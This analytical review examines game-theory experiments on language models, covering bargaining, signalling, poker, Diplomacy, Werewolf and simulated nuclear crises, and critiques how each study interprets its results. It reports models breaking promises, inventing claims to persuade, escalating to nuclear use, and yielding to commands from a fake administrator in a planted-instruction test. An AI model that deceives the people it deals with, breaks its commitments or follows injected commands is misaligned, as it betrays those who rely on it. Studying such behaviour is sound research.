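When a player received 40 points for refusing, R1-Distill, the only model in the study trained for reasoning, refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Bin Tareaf considers it the only model with the correct threshold for these payoffs. But if a threshold is the highest offer refused, Qwen2.5-7B's threshold of 40 was just as good, because a player offered 40 points receives 40 whether it accepts or refuses.

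Several models gave up points to refuse low offers in the ordinary game, as people do, but refusing isn't necessarily punishment. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 refused nearly every offer, and the offers included an even split. Qwen2.5-14B became much more willing to accept low offers once refusing earned more points, which is hard to reconcile with either self-interest or a dislike of unfair offers.

A threshold other than 40 doesn't by itself show that a model ignored the payoffs. A responder who has an α of 0.5 and doesn't mind finishing ahead would refuse 40 and accept 45. Average scores are even harder to interpret. The median model in the study made the payoff-maximising choice 61% of the time, but a model that refused everything would make it for at least six of the nine offers, or 67%.

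The models' offers also didn't match what they accepted as responders. Gemma-2 offered 22 points on average, which a copy of it would almost certainly have refused. Qwen2.5-7B offered 60 and kept 40, although a copy of it would have accepted 37, leaving the proposer with 63.

All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning in the Qwen3 models, so these results are weak evidence about frontier models. The loss from refusing is also only a number in a prompt. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) argues that a machine's refusal lacks social meaning because it doesn't enforce a norm.

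### Offers and counter-offers

Even a selfish responder can credibly refuse an offer if they get to make a counter-offer. Suppose the 100 points shrink by a fifth after each refusal. If the responder makes the final offer in round two, they can keep nearly all of the remaining 80, so the first proposer has to offer about 80 at the start. If there is a third round, the first proposer could keep the last 64 points, so the responder would have to offer 64 of the 80 in round two and would keep 16. The first proposer therefore offers 16 at the start and keeps 84.

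With no final round, each proposer keeps about 56 of the 100. A responder who waits one round can expect 80% of a proposer's share, so the proposer's share x satisfies x = 100 − 0.8x.

Researchers have built versions of this game for language models. In *GLEE* (2024), models bargain in ordinary language over a sum that loses value with delay. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) had two copies of a model discuss how to divide items they valued differently and then submit secret claims. If the claims were incompatible, both scored zero. In English, reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 32 to 88 out of 100, while Claude 4 already scored 90 without it. The scores reflect both following the required format and reaching an efficient deal, so they don't measure how well a model bargained for itself. In half of the games, the researchers also told both players to maximise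 their joint total.

*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) studies a similar game without conversation, in which each player has a private outside offer to fall back on. Each player has to guess how good the other's offer is, which is also the central difficulty in bargaining before a war.

### Bargaining in the shadow of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both could avoid the costs of war by agreeing on its likely result. His model treats war as a costly lottery. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, A would win all of it with probability p, and fighting costs A and B a and b respectively. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, which adds up to less than 1. Any agreement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b is at least as good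 as war for both.

For example, suppose A would win a war with probability 0.5 and A's cost of fighting is 0.1. B's cost is 0.1 with probability q and 0.3 otherwise, and only B knows which. War is worth 0.4 to a low-cost B, so it accepts any demand up to 0.6. War is worth only 0.2 to a high-cost B, so it accepts any demand up to 0.8.

Suppose A makes one demand, and B must accept it or fight. B always accepts a demand of 0.6. If A demands 0.8, B fights with probability q. War is worth 0.4 to A, so A gets 0.8 − 0.4q on average. Any demand between 0.6 and 0.8 carries the same risk of war for a smaller gain, and any demand above 0.8 makes war certain.

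| Chance that B's cost is low | A's payoff from demanding 0.6 | A's payoff from demanding 0.8 | Chance of war if A demands 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 80% |

A does better by risking war whenever q is below 0.5, the critical risk in this example. If A's own cost were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the critical risk would fall to 1/3. So a rational A can knowingly take a risk that ends in war, even though an even split would have given each side 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it gets from fighting.

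B can't prevent this just by announcing that its cost is low. If its cost were high, B would gain from making the same announcement, since a demand of 0.6 would leave it with 0.4 instead of 0.2. Fearon also showed that states may fight when neither can trust the other to keep an agreement.

B's choice here is much like the responder's in Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game. A low-cost B should refuse any share below 0.4, just as a responder with a guaranteed 40 points should refuse any offer below 40. In B's place, a model that played like Qwen3-8B would accept a tenth of the prize when fighting was worth four tenths.

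### Attack or wait

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, notes that relatively little research has tested the standard mechanisms of international relations on language models under controlled conditions. Chupilkin's game has no offers and no private information about costs, so it can't test the example above and is more relevant to the problem of trust.

In each period, two agents independently chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numerical payoffs. Attacking alone was best, then mutual restraint, then mutual attack, then being attacked without attacking. This ranking makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, not chicken. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games in each condition.

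| Condition | Games ending in war | Average peaceful periods before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% | 0.5 |
| Two agents, ten periods announced | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents with public messages, unknown length | 43% | 0.03 |

Announcing the game's length produced the unravelling that backward induction predicts, though not always immediately. Messages made war less common even though they weren't binding. The increase in war with three agents doesn't necessarily mean that each became more aggressive, because a third agent adds another chance for someone to attack. If agents attacked independently and equally often, adding a third would raise the rate of war from 65% to about 79%.

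Since the prompt gave only rankings, we can't calculate how much risk an agent should have accepted. An attack also ended the game, so the victim could not retaliate. Agents therefore had less reason to show restraint than in the repeated prisoner's dilemmas of earlier sections.

### The Greenland Sovereignty Game

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight frontier models act out the dispute over the United States' attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark. Their study starts from a small game in which the United States offers partnership or applies pressure, and Denmark accepts or resists. Each cell lists the United States' payoff first.

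| | Denmark accepts | Denmark resists |
|---|---|---|
| **United States offers partnership** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **United States applies pressure** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Denmark ranks its outcomes like a driver in chicken, preferring to resist an offer but give way to pressure. The United States does better by applying pressure whatever Denmark does, because it prefers deadlock to being rebuffed. Unless other countries intervene, the only equilibrium is therefore for the United States to apply pressure and Denmark to give way. Adl and Williams argue that NATO members would intervene only if they expected enough others to join them.

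The simulation was much larger, with models playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. In each round they chose simultaneously, after seeing what had happened in earlier rounds. Four of the eight available moves counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and threatening to leave an alliance. The other four were making a direct offer, appealing to an institution, appealing to values and conceding. No move started a war, and the game did not include a probability of winning one.

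Adl and Williams varied the prompt. One version presented the acquisition as a real possibility that might involve coercion, and another stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. In the English games, escalatory moves made up 10.7% of moves under the baseline prompt, 28.6% under the coercive one and 10.9% under the legal one. All eight models reacted to the coercive prompt in the same direction. The table shows each model's score on an index that combines escalation, broken commitments and norm violations.

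| Model | Baseline prompt | Coercive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.065 | 0.248 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.073 | 0.233 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.089 | 0.213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.073 | 0.207 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.053 | 0.206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.082 | 0.162 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.066 | 0.135 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.061 | 0.077 |

These figures pool all six roles, so some of the extra escalation may have come from Denmark or Greenland resisting pressure. The increase therefore doesn't show that the models became more likely to coerce a weaker country. Adl and Williams also report that Chinese models differed from Western ones, but DeepSeek's scores were close to those of Grok and Mistral. The comparison includes only three Chinese models, so it is less certain than the tens of thousands of individual moves make it look.

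In their test of coalitions, Adl and Williams expected that prompting Russia to act as a spoiler would increase escalation by making NATO members doubt that others would enforce the rules. Instead, escalation fell from 22.2% to 16.1%. They suggest that an obvious troublemaker helped the other players coordinate on restraint, and they consider the theory's mechanism supported even though the effect went in the opposite direction. The simulation doesn't test that explanation, and this result gives little support to a theory that could also have fit the opposite result.

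They also report that games beginning with military moves tended to escalate further, and they interpret this as a tipping point. But an aggressive model or a coercive prompt would produce the same pattern by raising escalation in every round.

#### How much of the data came from models

In some of the 3,615 stored games, a mock adapter, a program that stands in for a model, made all the moves. Adl and Williams identified these games mainly by their speed, since mock replies took about two milliseconds and real model replies about 24 seconds.

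| Language | Real | Mock | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,185 | 317 | 70 |
| Danish | 0 | 428 | 98 |
| Mandarin | 0 | 415 | 102 |

Adl and Williams call their comparisons between languages exploratory and base their main tests on the English games, but 15% of those games were also mock or uncertain. When a call to a model failed, the simulator recorded a direct offer, which inflated cooperation. This happened at least once in 524 games. The effect of the coercive prompt is large enough that these errors are unlikely to have created it, but its exact size is uncertain.

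The researchers present another result as a main finding, although it rests largely on games that may contain no model behaviour. After excluding games with failed calls, they found 58 in which the United States won concessions without coercion. They attribute this ability only to DeepSeek, Claude and Kimi, and describe a five-move strategy that DeepSeek repeated in 32 of the games. But 49 of the 58 games were in Danish or Mandarin, and no games in those languages were classed as real. At least 23 of DeepSeek's 32 successes must therefore have been in those languages. A mock program could easily repeat the same five moves, so the pattern is poor evidence of a diplomatic strategy.

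### Inferring payoffs from choices

Adl and Williams also tried to infer what each model cared about from its moves, a method known as inverse game theory. They assigned each move a gain or loss for the player and for others, and recorded whether it broke a norm or an earlier commitment. They then assumed that a model values a move as follows:

value = α(own gain) + βk(other's gain) − γ(gap between the gains) − δ(norm broken) − η(commitment broken)

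Here k is 1 if the other side's last move was cooperative, −1 if it was escalatory and 0 otherwise. The estimation finds the five weights that make the observed moves most likely, assuming that the probability of choosing a move is proportional to e raised to that move's value. For instance, if a model chooses one move three times as often as another, the two moves' fitted values should differ by about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3.

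Claude had the largest estimated dislike of breaking norms, with a δ of 4.64. Kimi's δ was −1.17, as if breaking a norm made a move more attractive. When the researchers tested the method on artificial players with known weights, the average errors were 56 to 106% of the range of true values. They therefore trust only the signs of the weights and the order of the models, but 5 of the 40 signs changed when they removed games with failed calls.

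The method also assumes that models choose according to their payoffs, a deeper problem that more data wouldn't solve. Suppose two copies of a model go straight in 9% of rounds of chicken, with the earlier payoffs and an unknown crash payoff. If they are playing the mixed equilibrium, the crash must be worth about −19, as calculated earlier. If each is instead responding to the other's 9% rate with the kind of randomness Adl and Williams use, the crash must be worth about −45. If the model swerves out of habit, we can't infer the crash payoff from its choices.

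Adl and Williams fit each player separately, treating the others' past moves as given, rather than assuming a full equilibrium. They still assume that a model tends to pick the moves that rank highest under its estimated weights, so fitting the weights can't test that assumption. A fairer test is whether the weights predict data the researchers didn't use to estimate them.

Their own theory provides one such prediction, that the United States is less likely to coerce when 3β + 4γ exceeds α, meaning that concern for reciprocity and equality outweighs material gain. All eight models met this condition, so it can't explain why some escalated much more than others. Kimi met it by the widest margin yet escalated the most.

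## Bluffing and signalling

A threat works only if the other side thinks it might be real. A bluff is a threat or signal from a player who wouldn't follow through. A good bluffer must bluff at a profitable rate and judge whether opponents are bluffing, but studies of language models often treat a false message as evidence of skill. Many models will say one thing and do another, but there is much less evidence that they do so at a profitable rate.

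### Cheap talk, costly signals and commitment

Cheap talk is communication that binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs, such as the defender's claim in the previous section to have low costs of war. When players' interests conflict completely, cheap talk carries no information in equilibrium, which theorists call babbling. However, according to *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), people tend to reveal more than an equilibrium sender would, and receivers can trust biased senders too much.

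A costly signal can be more convincing, and Fearon distinguished two kinds in 1997. A state sinks costs when it takes on an expense up front, such as mobilising troops, whether or not it later fights. It ties its hands when it makes a public threat that would embarrass it only if it backed down.

A sunk cost identifies resolute states only if weak states would lose more than they gain by incurring it. Suppose that making a challenger back off is worth 4 points. If a resolute state loses 2 points by mobilising and a weak one loses 6, only the resolute state benefits from mobilising. The economist Michael Spence used the same condition to explain why employers might value a costly qualification. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) notes that his model also has an equilibrium in which both types behave alike. A costly signal therefore won't necessarily reveal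 whether a state is resolute.

Tying hands can turn a bluff into a commitment. If the payoff is 1 for conceding and −10 for war, a state that would lose more than 11 points by abandoning a public threat would rather fight than concede. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a side can gain by removing its own options, like a driver in chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

### How much bluffing equilibrium requires

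Suppose a challenger can press a demand or back off after a defender threatens to fight. With the payoffs of severe chicken, the challenger gets 5 if the defender gives way, 1 for backing off and −10 for a war. If pressing leads to war with probability r, it pays 5(1 − r) − 10r on average. That is at least as good as backing off if r is no higher than:

(win − concede) / (win − disaster) = (5 − 1) / (5 + 10) = 4/15

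The challenger's critical risk is therefore about 27%.

Now suppose that 10% of defenders would really fight, and that these always threaten. If weak defenders never bluffed, every threat would be real and the challenger would always back off when threatened, so any weak defender would gain by bluffing. If they all bluffed, only 10% of threats would be real, and the challenger would press every time. In equilibrium, weak defenders therefore bluff some of the time but not always.

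In equilibrium, weak defenders bluff just often enough that 4/15 of threats are real. If they threaten with probability x, then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9x) must equal 4/15, so x is about 31%, and 37.5% of all defenders threaten. Pressing after a threat then carries a 4/15 chance of war, which leaves the challenger indifferent between pressing and backing off.

The challenger also has to press at a rate that makes weak defenders indifferent between bluffing and conceding. Suppose a weak defender gets 1 point by conceding at once and 5 if a threat works, but loses L extra points if it threatens and then gives way. The two choices have the same expected value when the challenger presses after a threat with probability 4/(4 + L).

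| Cost of a failed bluff (L) | Challenger presses after a threat | Crises ending in war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 8% |
| 4 | 50% | 5% |
| 8 | 33% | 3.3% |

A larger penalty for a failed bluff makes the challenger press less often, so wars become rarer. It doesn't make weak defenders bluff less often, because their rate depends on the challenger's payoffs. If there were no penalty, the challenger would have to press every time.

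These results depend on every threat looking the same. In Fearon's models, where leaders can choose how costly a signal to send, they never bluff in equilibrium. The results also depend on the share of resolute defenders, because if it were above 4/15, the challenger would back off even if every weak defender bluffed.

### Messages that cost nothing

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can carry some information when interests partly overlap. In their model, a sender learns a number between 0 and 1, and a receiver who can't see it picks an action. The receiver wants the action to match the number, while the sender wants it to exceed the number by a known amount, called the bias.

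With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, one for numbers below 0.26 and one for the rest. The receiver responds to each message with the midpoint of its range, 0.13 or 0.63. A sender whose number is exactly 0.26 wants an action of 0.38, which is equally far from both. Senders with lower numbers prefer the first message and those with higher numbers prefer the second, so nobody gains by lying. With a larger bias, an equilibrium can have fewer messages.

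In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the sender's role in about 39,600 trials. The table shows the share of information about the number that the messages conveyed, where 100% means they revealed it completely. These averages exclude Llama 3.3 because it often broke the required format.

| Bias | Messages in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models |
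|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

The models usually reported the true number plus their bias instead of being vague. A receiver who notices this can subtract the bias and recover the number, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing.

Revealing so much didn't hurt the models' results, though. The sender's loss is the squared distance between the receiver's action and the one the sender wanted. With a bias of 0.12, the models' median loss was 0.016. The equilibrium loss is higher, about 0.050, because the receiver is poorly informed in equilibrium and often picks an action that suits neither side. In equilibrium terms, the models' mistake was to miss a further gain, since a sender facing a receiver who always subtracts 0.12 could add 0.24 and nearly always get the action it wants. A statistical program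 fitted to the models' messages played the receiver, so the experiment can't show how the models would adjust to a receiver who stopped believing them.

Telling the models to maximise their payoff or to be honest barely changed their messages. After a hint about the number of intervals in the equilibrium, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99% of messages, while the other models did so in at most 0.5%. The reasoning models could therefore work out the equilibrium messages but didn't use them without the hint. The planned scoring program initially missed this result because it read "Interval 7" as the number 7. It rated GPT-5.5's messages as almost uninformative, although 80% of them named the exact equilibrium intervals.

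Other experiments compare what models announce with what they do. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) told nine models what they had publicly announced and how many others in their group had announced the same move, then asked them to act. The models broke the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios on average, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The study calls this lying, but the prompt supplied the announcement. If the prompts announced each of two moves equally often, a model that ignored the announcements would break half of them without intending to deceive anyone.

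*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) had models secretly choose a move and then write their own message about it. One of its games is a form of matching pennies, so equilibrium messages carry no information. A model that always lied would be as easy to exploit as one that always told the truth, because the opponent could reverse its messages. Reasoning models wrote more before sending a message that contradicted their move. That fits deliberate deception, but a confused model might also reason for longer.

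### Bluffing in poker

In poker, a bluff is a bet with a weak hand. Kuhn poker, a tiny version of the game, has known equilibrium bluffing rates. Two players each put in one chip and draw one card from a jack, queen and king, and either can bet one more chip. A player holding the queen who faces a bet loses 1 chip by folding, wins 2 by calling a bluff and loses 2 by calling a king. Their critical risk is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 3/4, so one in four of the bets they face should be a bluff.

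*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes equilibria in which, after the first player passes, the second always bets with the king, bets with the jack one time in three and never bets with the queen. The first player calls with the queen often enough that bluffing with the jack is no better for the second player than passing.

*Skill Issue* (2026), which compared models' play across languages, found that Gemma bet often but hardly ever bluffed. It bet with the king at least 92% of the time and with the queen 42 to 63% of the time, depending on the language, but with the jack at most 2.4% of the time. A player who bets that often with the king should bet with the jack about 31 to 33% of the time. An opponent holding the queen could safely fold to all of Gemma's bets, so Gemma would win fewer chips with its kings. Qwen3-4B, another small model, was more aggressive.

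#### Against a near-equilibrium program

In Texas Hold'em, players combine two private cards with up to five shared ones. The game is too large for its equilibrium rates to fit in a short table, but programs can approximate them. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had 14 models play 5,000 hands each against one such program. Their own company sells access to the program as part of a poker training service. They measured results in big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

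GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16, while GPT-4 lost 136. Always folding would have lost 65. Before the shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands and called with most of the others, so an observant opponent could fold to its re-raises. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 also misread whether its cards shared a suit.

The program plays a fixed strategy, so it doesn't take advantage of a player who bluffs too rarely. The losses came only from moves that are bad even against equilibrium play. Provost and colleagues expect that an opponent who looked for patterns could win more.

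Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, asked eight model configurations how often a player should take each action with a given hand. The models identified the solver's most frequent action 57% of the time, and 76% of the time after receiving rules derived from the solver's play. The average distance between their probabilities and the solver's fell from 0.211 to 0.100. This test measured the probabilities the models stated, so it doesn't show whether they would follow those probabilities in play.

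In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave models rules written by experienced players and had them play against the same program that Provost and colleagues used.

| Model | Loss without rules | Loss with rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 | 8.0 |

Li and colleagues argue that models already know the relevant ideas but apply the wrong one to a given hand. But the rules also limited the models to reasonable actions, so some of the improvement probably did not require better judgement.

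#### Contests between models

Kaggle Game Arena is a public platform where language models compete at games. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes its poker contest, in which ten models played a total of 900,000 hands. The researchers dealt each sequence of cards twice, with the players swapping seats, to reduce the effect of luck. The table shows results for six of the models and how often they re-raised or folded when the opponent opened with a raise.

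| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Re-raised | Folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 | 35% | 8% |
| Grok 4 | 27.1 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 | 12% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 6% | 44% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 31% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 18% | 21% |

Raise and re-raise rates don't measure bluffing directly, because a player can also raise with a strong hand, but they do show that aggression alone doesn't win. GPT-5 mini opened with a raise 98% of the time when it acted first and lost by far the most. Grok 4 re-raised nearly five times as often as Claude Opus 4.5, and both made money. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) found something similar in two programs that aren't language models. One bluffed less often than the other but succeeded more often, and their overall results were comparable.

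*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) tried to score bluffing in 1,000 hands among seven models. The researchers counted aggressive moves with weak hands, had a language model judge whether each was intentional, and considered whether the bluff was plausible and successful. Grok 4 had the highest bluffing score, but Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips. The score combines willingness to bluff with success at it, so it can't show whether Grok bluffed at the right rate.

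A good player should also bluff less against someone who keeps calling, but there is little evidence on whether models do. Game Arena gave models a good opportunity to learn this, since they saw the history of up to 100 hands and both players' cards after every hand. But the published statistics average over whole matches, so they don't show whether any model changed strategy during a match. In Poker Arena, notes from earlier sessions seemed to help GPT-5.4 and hurt Kimi K2, but with only ten sessions per condition, either difference could be chance. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that some larger models could beat programs that didn't play an equilibrium strategy, but a model could do this without adapting if its usual play happened to exploit the opponent's weaknesses.

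### Promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate and then reveal their moves at the same time, so they can break any promise. In 2022, Meta's Cicero reached human-level play by combining a language model with a separate planning system. A later analysis attributed its success mainly to strategy rather than communication.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models without special training. Each model played France in Diplomacy against weaker language models. For four of the models tested, the researchers used GPT-4o to find promises in eight games and check whether the next moves kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises, and Kimi K2 broke 51%. The table shows the share that each model broke, by type of promise.

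| Model | Neutrality | Defence, such as non-aggression | Joint attack | Support for another unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would limit them most, but incompetence could produce the same pattern. The researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but has to write a correct order to support another unit, and the models often got these orders wrong. Kimi broke promises of neutrality and defence more than twice as often as Gemini, which is better evidence of betrayal.

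The judge is another source of error. Three runs of GPT-4o agreed on 84% of a sample of messages, but that doesn't show that people would agree with them. Diplomacy is too complex for anyone to calculate an equilibrium rate of betrayal, and the study gives no rate for expert players. The results therefore show that the models often didn't keep their promises, but not whether breaking them helped them. Kimi was aggressive towards weak opponents and more restrained towards stronger ones. That may be a sensible adjustment, but the researchers measured the tone of its messages, not how often it kept its word.

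### Reading other players' signals

A player who never bluffs can still lose by believing another player's bluff. In Liar's Poker, players hold hidden digits and take turns making higher bids about how often a digit appears across all the hands, until someone challenges. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that OpenAI models chose their bids by a fixed calculation of probabilities and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. A program trained for the game won 55% of 1,000 hands against o3, a small margin that is unlikely to be due to chance.

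A model that is good at deceiving may not be good at detecting deception. In the persuasion games of *Verification Required* (2026), Kimi K2 did well as a sender, partly by inventing and exaggerating claims, but poorly as a receiver. In a larger version of the game, receivers caught and penalised Kimi K2's invented claims more often, and Grok 4.1 Fast overtook it. When senders had to make verifiable disclosures, they mostly stopped inventing facts and instead left out unfavourable ones.

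Receivers can also fall for signals that have nothing to do with the game. Duffy and colleagues had models play Turkey and try to win over hostile powers, which were all played by Mistral Small. Lies improved relations in 11% of attempts, and commands from a fake administrator in 31%. The experiment tests resistance to planted instructions more than judgement about threats, and it used only one small receiving model.

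The game Werewolf tests how well players deceive and how well they detect deception. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the rest try to identify them and vote them out. In about 31,000 games on Game Arena, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash helped their team both as werewolves and as villagers, so a model can be good at both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the Seer, a villager who can learn other players' roles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to share what they knew without attracting suspicion. A state that really would fight faces the same problem when it tries to show that it isn't bluffing.

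## Simulated nuclear crises between language models

The best-known evidence that language models are reckless in a crisis is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which ran 21 simulated crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side raised the prospect of nuclear weapons in every game, and no model chose any of the eight options for conceding. But the side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and territory decided the winner, so a player who only wanted to win had good reason to escalate and none to concede.

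### How a game works

Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 329 turns. One model led State Alpha, which had the stronger nuclear arsenal, and the other led State Beta, which had the larger army. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next action, and then simultaneously chose a signal announcing what they would do and the action they would actually take.

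The 30 possible actions formed an escalation ladder, a list ordered from concession to all-out war. Payne adapted it from one by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Each action had a number, but Payne showed the models only the descriptions.

| Part of the ladder | Options | Numbers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | 8 | −95 to −5 | Surrender, pulling back troops, symbolic gestures of restraint |
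| Status quo | 1 | 0 | Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions |
| Conventional | 11 | 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions, full-scale assault |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Nuclear warnings, a test explosion, a strike on a military target |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Several strikes, threats to destroy cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | An attack on the capital and population centres |

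The side with the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers. Using nuclear weapons against conventional forces brought an extra advantage. Threats to destroy cities, at 850 and 950, counted as only 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Fighting also reduced both sides' conventional forces, by about 23% in a turn when both chose 450 and by 70% when both chose 1000.

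A side won outright if it led by 5 units of territory. A game also ended if one side surrendered, if both chose strategic nuclear war in the same turn, or if time ran out, in which case the side with more territory won. The sides could not end the crisis by agreement, and every game produced a winner. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by contrast, describes simulations in which decisive victories were rare and stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining were the most common outcomes.

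### What the loser suffers

Under the rules, the only penalty for nuclear war was the loss of forces. A win achieved by attacking the enemy's capital counted as much as a win without nuclear weapons. The stakes appeared only in the scenario description given to the models.

| Scenario | Time limit in the prompt | What the prompt says about losing or backing down |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Allies defect to the rival |
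| Power transition (two versions) | None | The rising power stays subordinate, or the declining one loses its global position |
| Resource race | 15 turns | The winner takes all the minerals, and the loser becomes technologically obsolete |
| First strike | 15 turns | Failing to act first means "certain destruction" |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | The government falls, and its leaders face prison or execution |
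| Standoff | 12 turns | A major strategic defeat, with a risk of further losses |

The standoff prompt also warned that a miscalculation could be catastrophic. The regime survival prompt acknowledged the nuclear taboo but said that the player must consider every option. The first strike prompt encouraged nuclear use most strongly. It stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that used nuclear weapons in that scenario was following its instructions.

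The game's code may have contained more encouragement. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Shall we play a game?*, submitted by nick238, quoted a line from the code that described nuclear options as potentially "important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake" and also called for careful consideration. The line isn't among the prompts in the paper's appendix, so this evidence is second-hand.

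### Was escalation a best response?

The table below shows what a player's lead or deficit would be at the end of a turn, in points on the ladder. The scoring rule converts these points into territory. The figures apply after someone has used a nuclear weapon, which makes threats count in full. They exclude the extra advantage of using nuclear weapons against conventional forces.

| Your action | Opponent launches an assault (80) | Opponent makes one nuclear strike (450) | Opponent makes several strikes (725) |
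|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic concession (−5) | −85 | −455 | −730 |
| Full-scale assault (80) | 0 | −370 | −645 |
| One nuclear strike (450) | +370 | 0 | −275 |
| Final nuclear warning (950) | +870 | +500 | +225 |

Whatever the opponent does, the highest action short of strategic nuclear war gains the most territory, and conceding loses the most. Strategic nuclear war would gain even more, unless the opponent chose it too. The game resembles chicken only at that level. Below it, there is no disaster that both sides must avoid, so a player can stand firm without fearing that the opponent will too.

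Restraint could still help a player who wanted to preserve its forces for later turns. But under the published rules, territory depends on which side goes further up the ladder, not directly on the size of each side's forces, so an unused arsenal was worth very little. This explains why GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against other models despite having the stronger arsenal, a result that Payne treats as a challenge to theories of power.

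The descriptions of defeat gave the models another reason to take risks. In the previous section, a challenger who got 5 for winning, 1 for conceding and −10 for war had a critical risk of about 27%. If conceding means the end of the government and is also worth −10, the critical risk rises to (5 + 10)/(5 + 10), or 100%. Standing firm is then at least as good as conceding, however likely war is. A leader fighting over mineral rights should have accepted much less risk, but the scoring rule was the same in every scenario.

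The eight unused concessions are poor evidence that models can't or won't back down, because none of the endings rewarded a concession and several prompts described backing down as ruinous. Conceding would have made sense only for a player who cared about something besides winning, such as the number of people killed.

The claim that no model ever gave ground also depends on how the ladder classifies the options. Models chose to return all their forces to their pre-crisis positions 45 times, about 7% of their actions. This is classified as the status quo, but "symbolic gestures of restraint" are classified as a concession. Pulling back all forces could easily have looked like the bigger concession to a model that saw only the descriptions.

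The models escalated less than was optimal under the scoring rule. The average action was below 200 for Claude and Gemini, while a player who cared only about territory would usually have gone much higher. The models may not have known this, because the published scenario prompts don't explain how actions change territory. They may also have had aims other than territory. GPT-5.2 often wrote that it wanted to avoid a nuclear spiral, even when it was losing. *How objectives, wording and the menu of moves change escalation* covers experiments that test this directly by altering the models' aims and options.

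### How often the models used nuclear weapons

The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level of the ladder.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Tactical use (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | Strategic war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage has a denominator of 14, because a model's game against a copy of itself counts twice. Claude reached the tactical level 12 times and GPT-5.2 9 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

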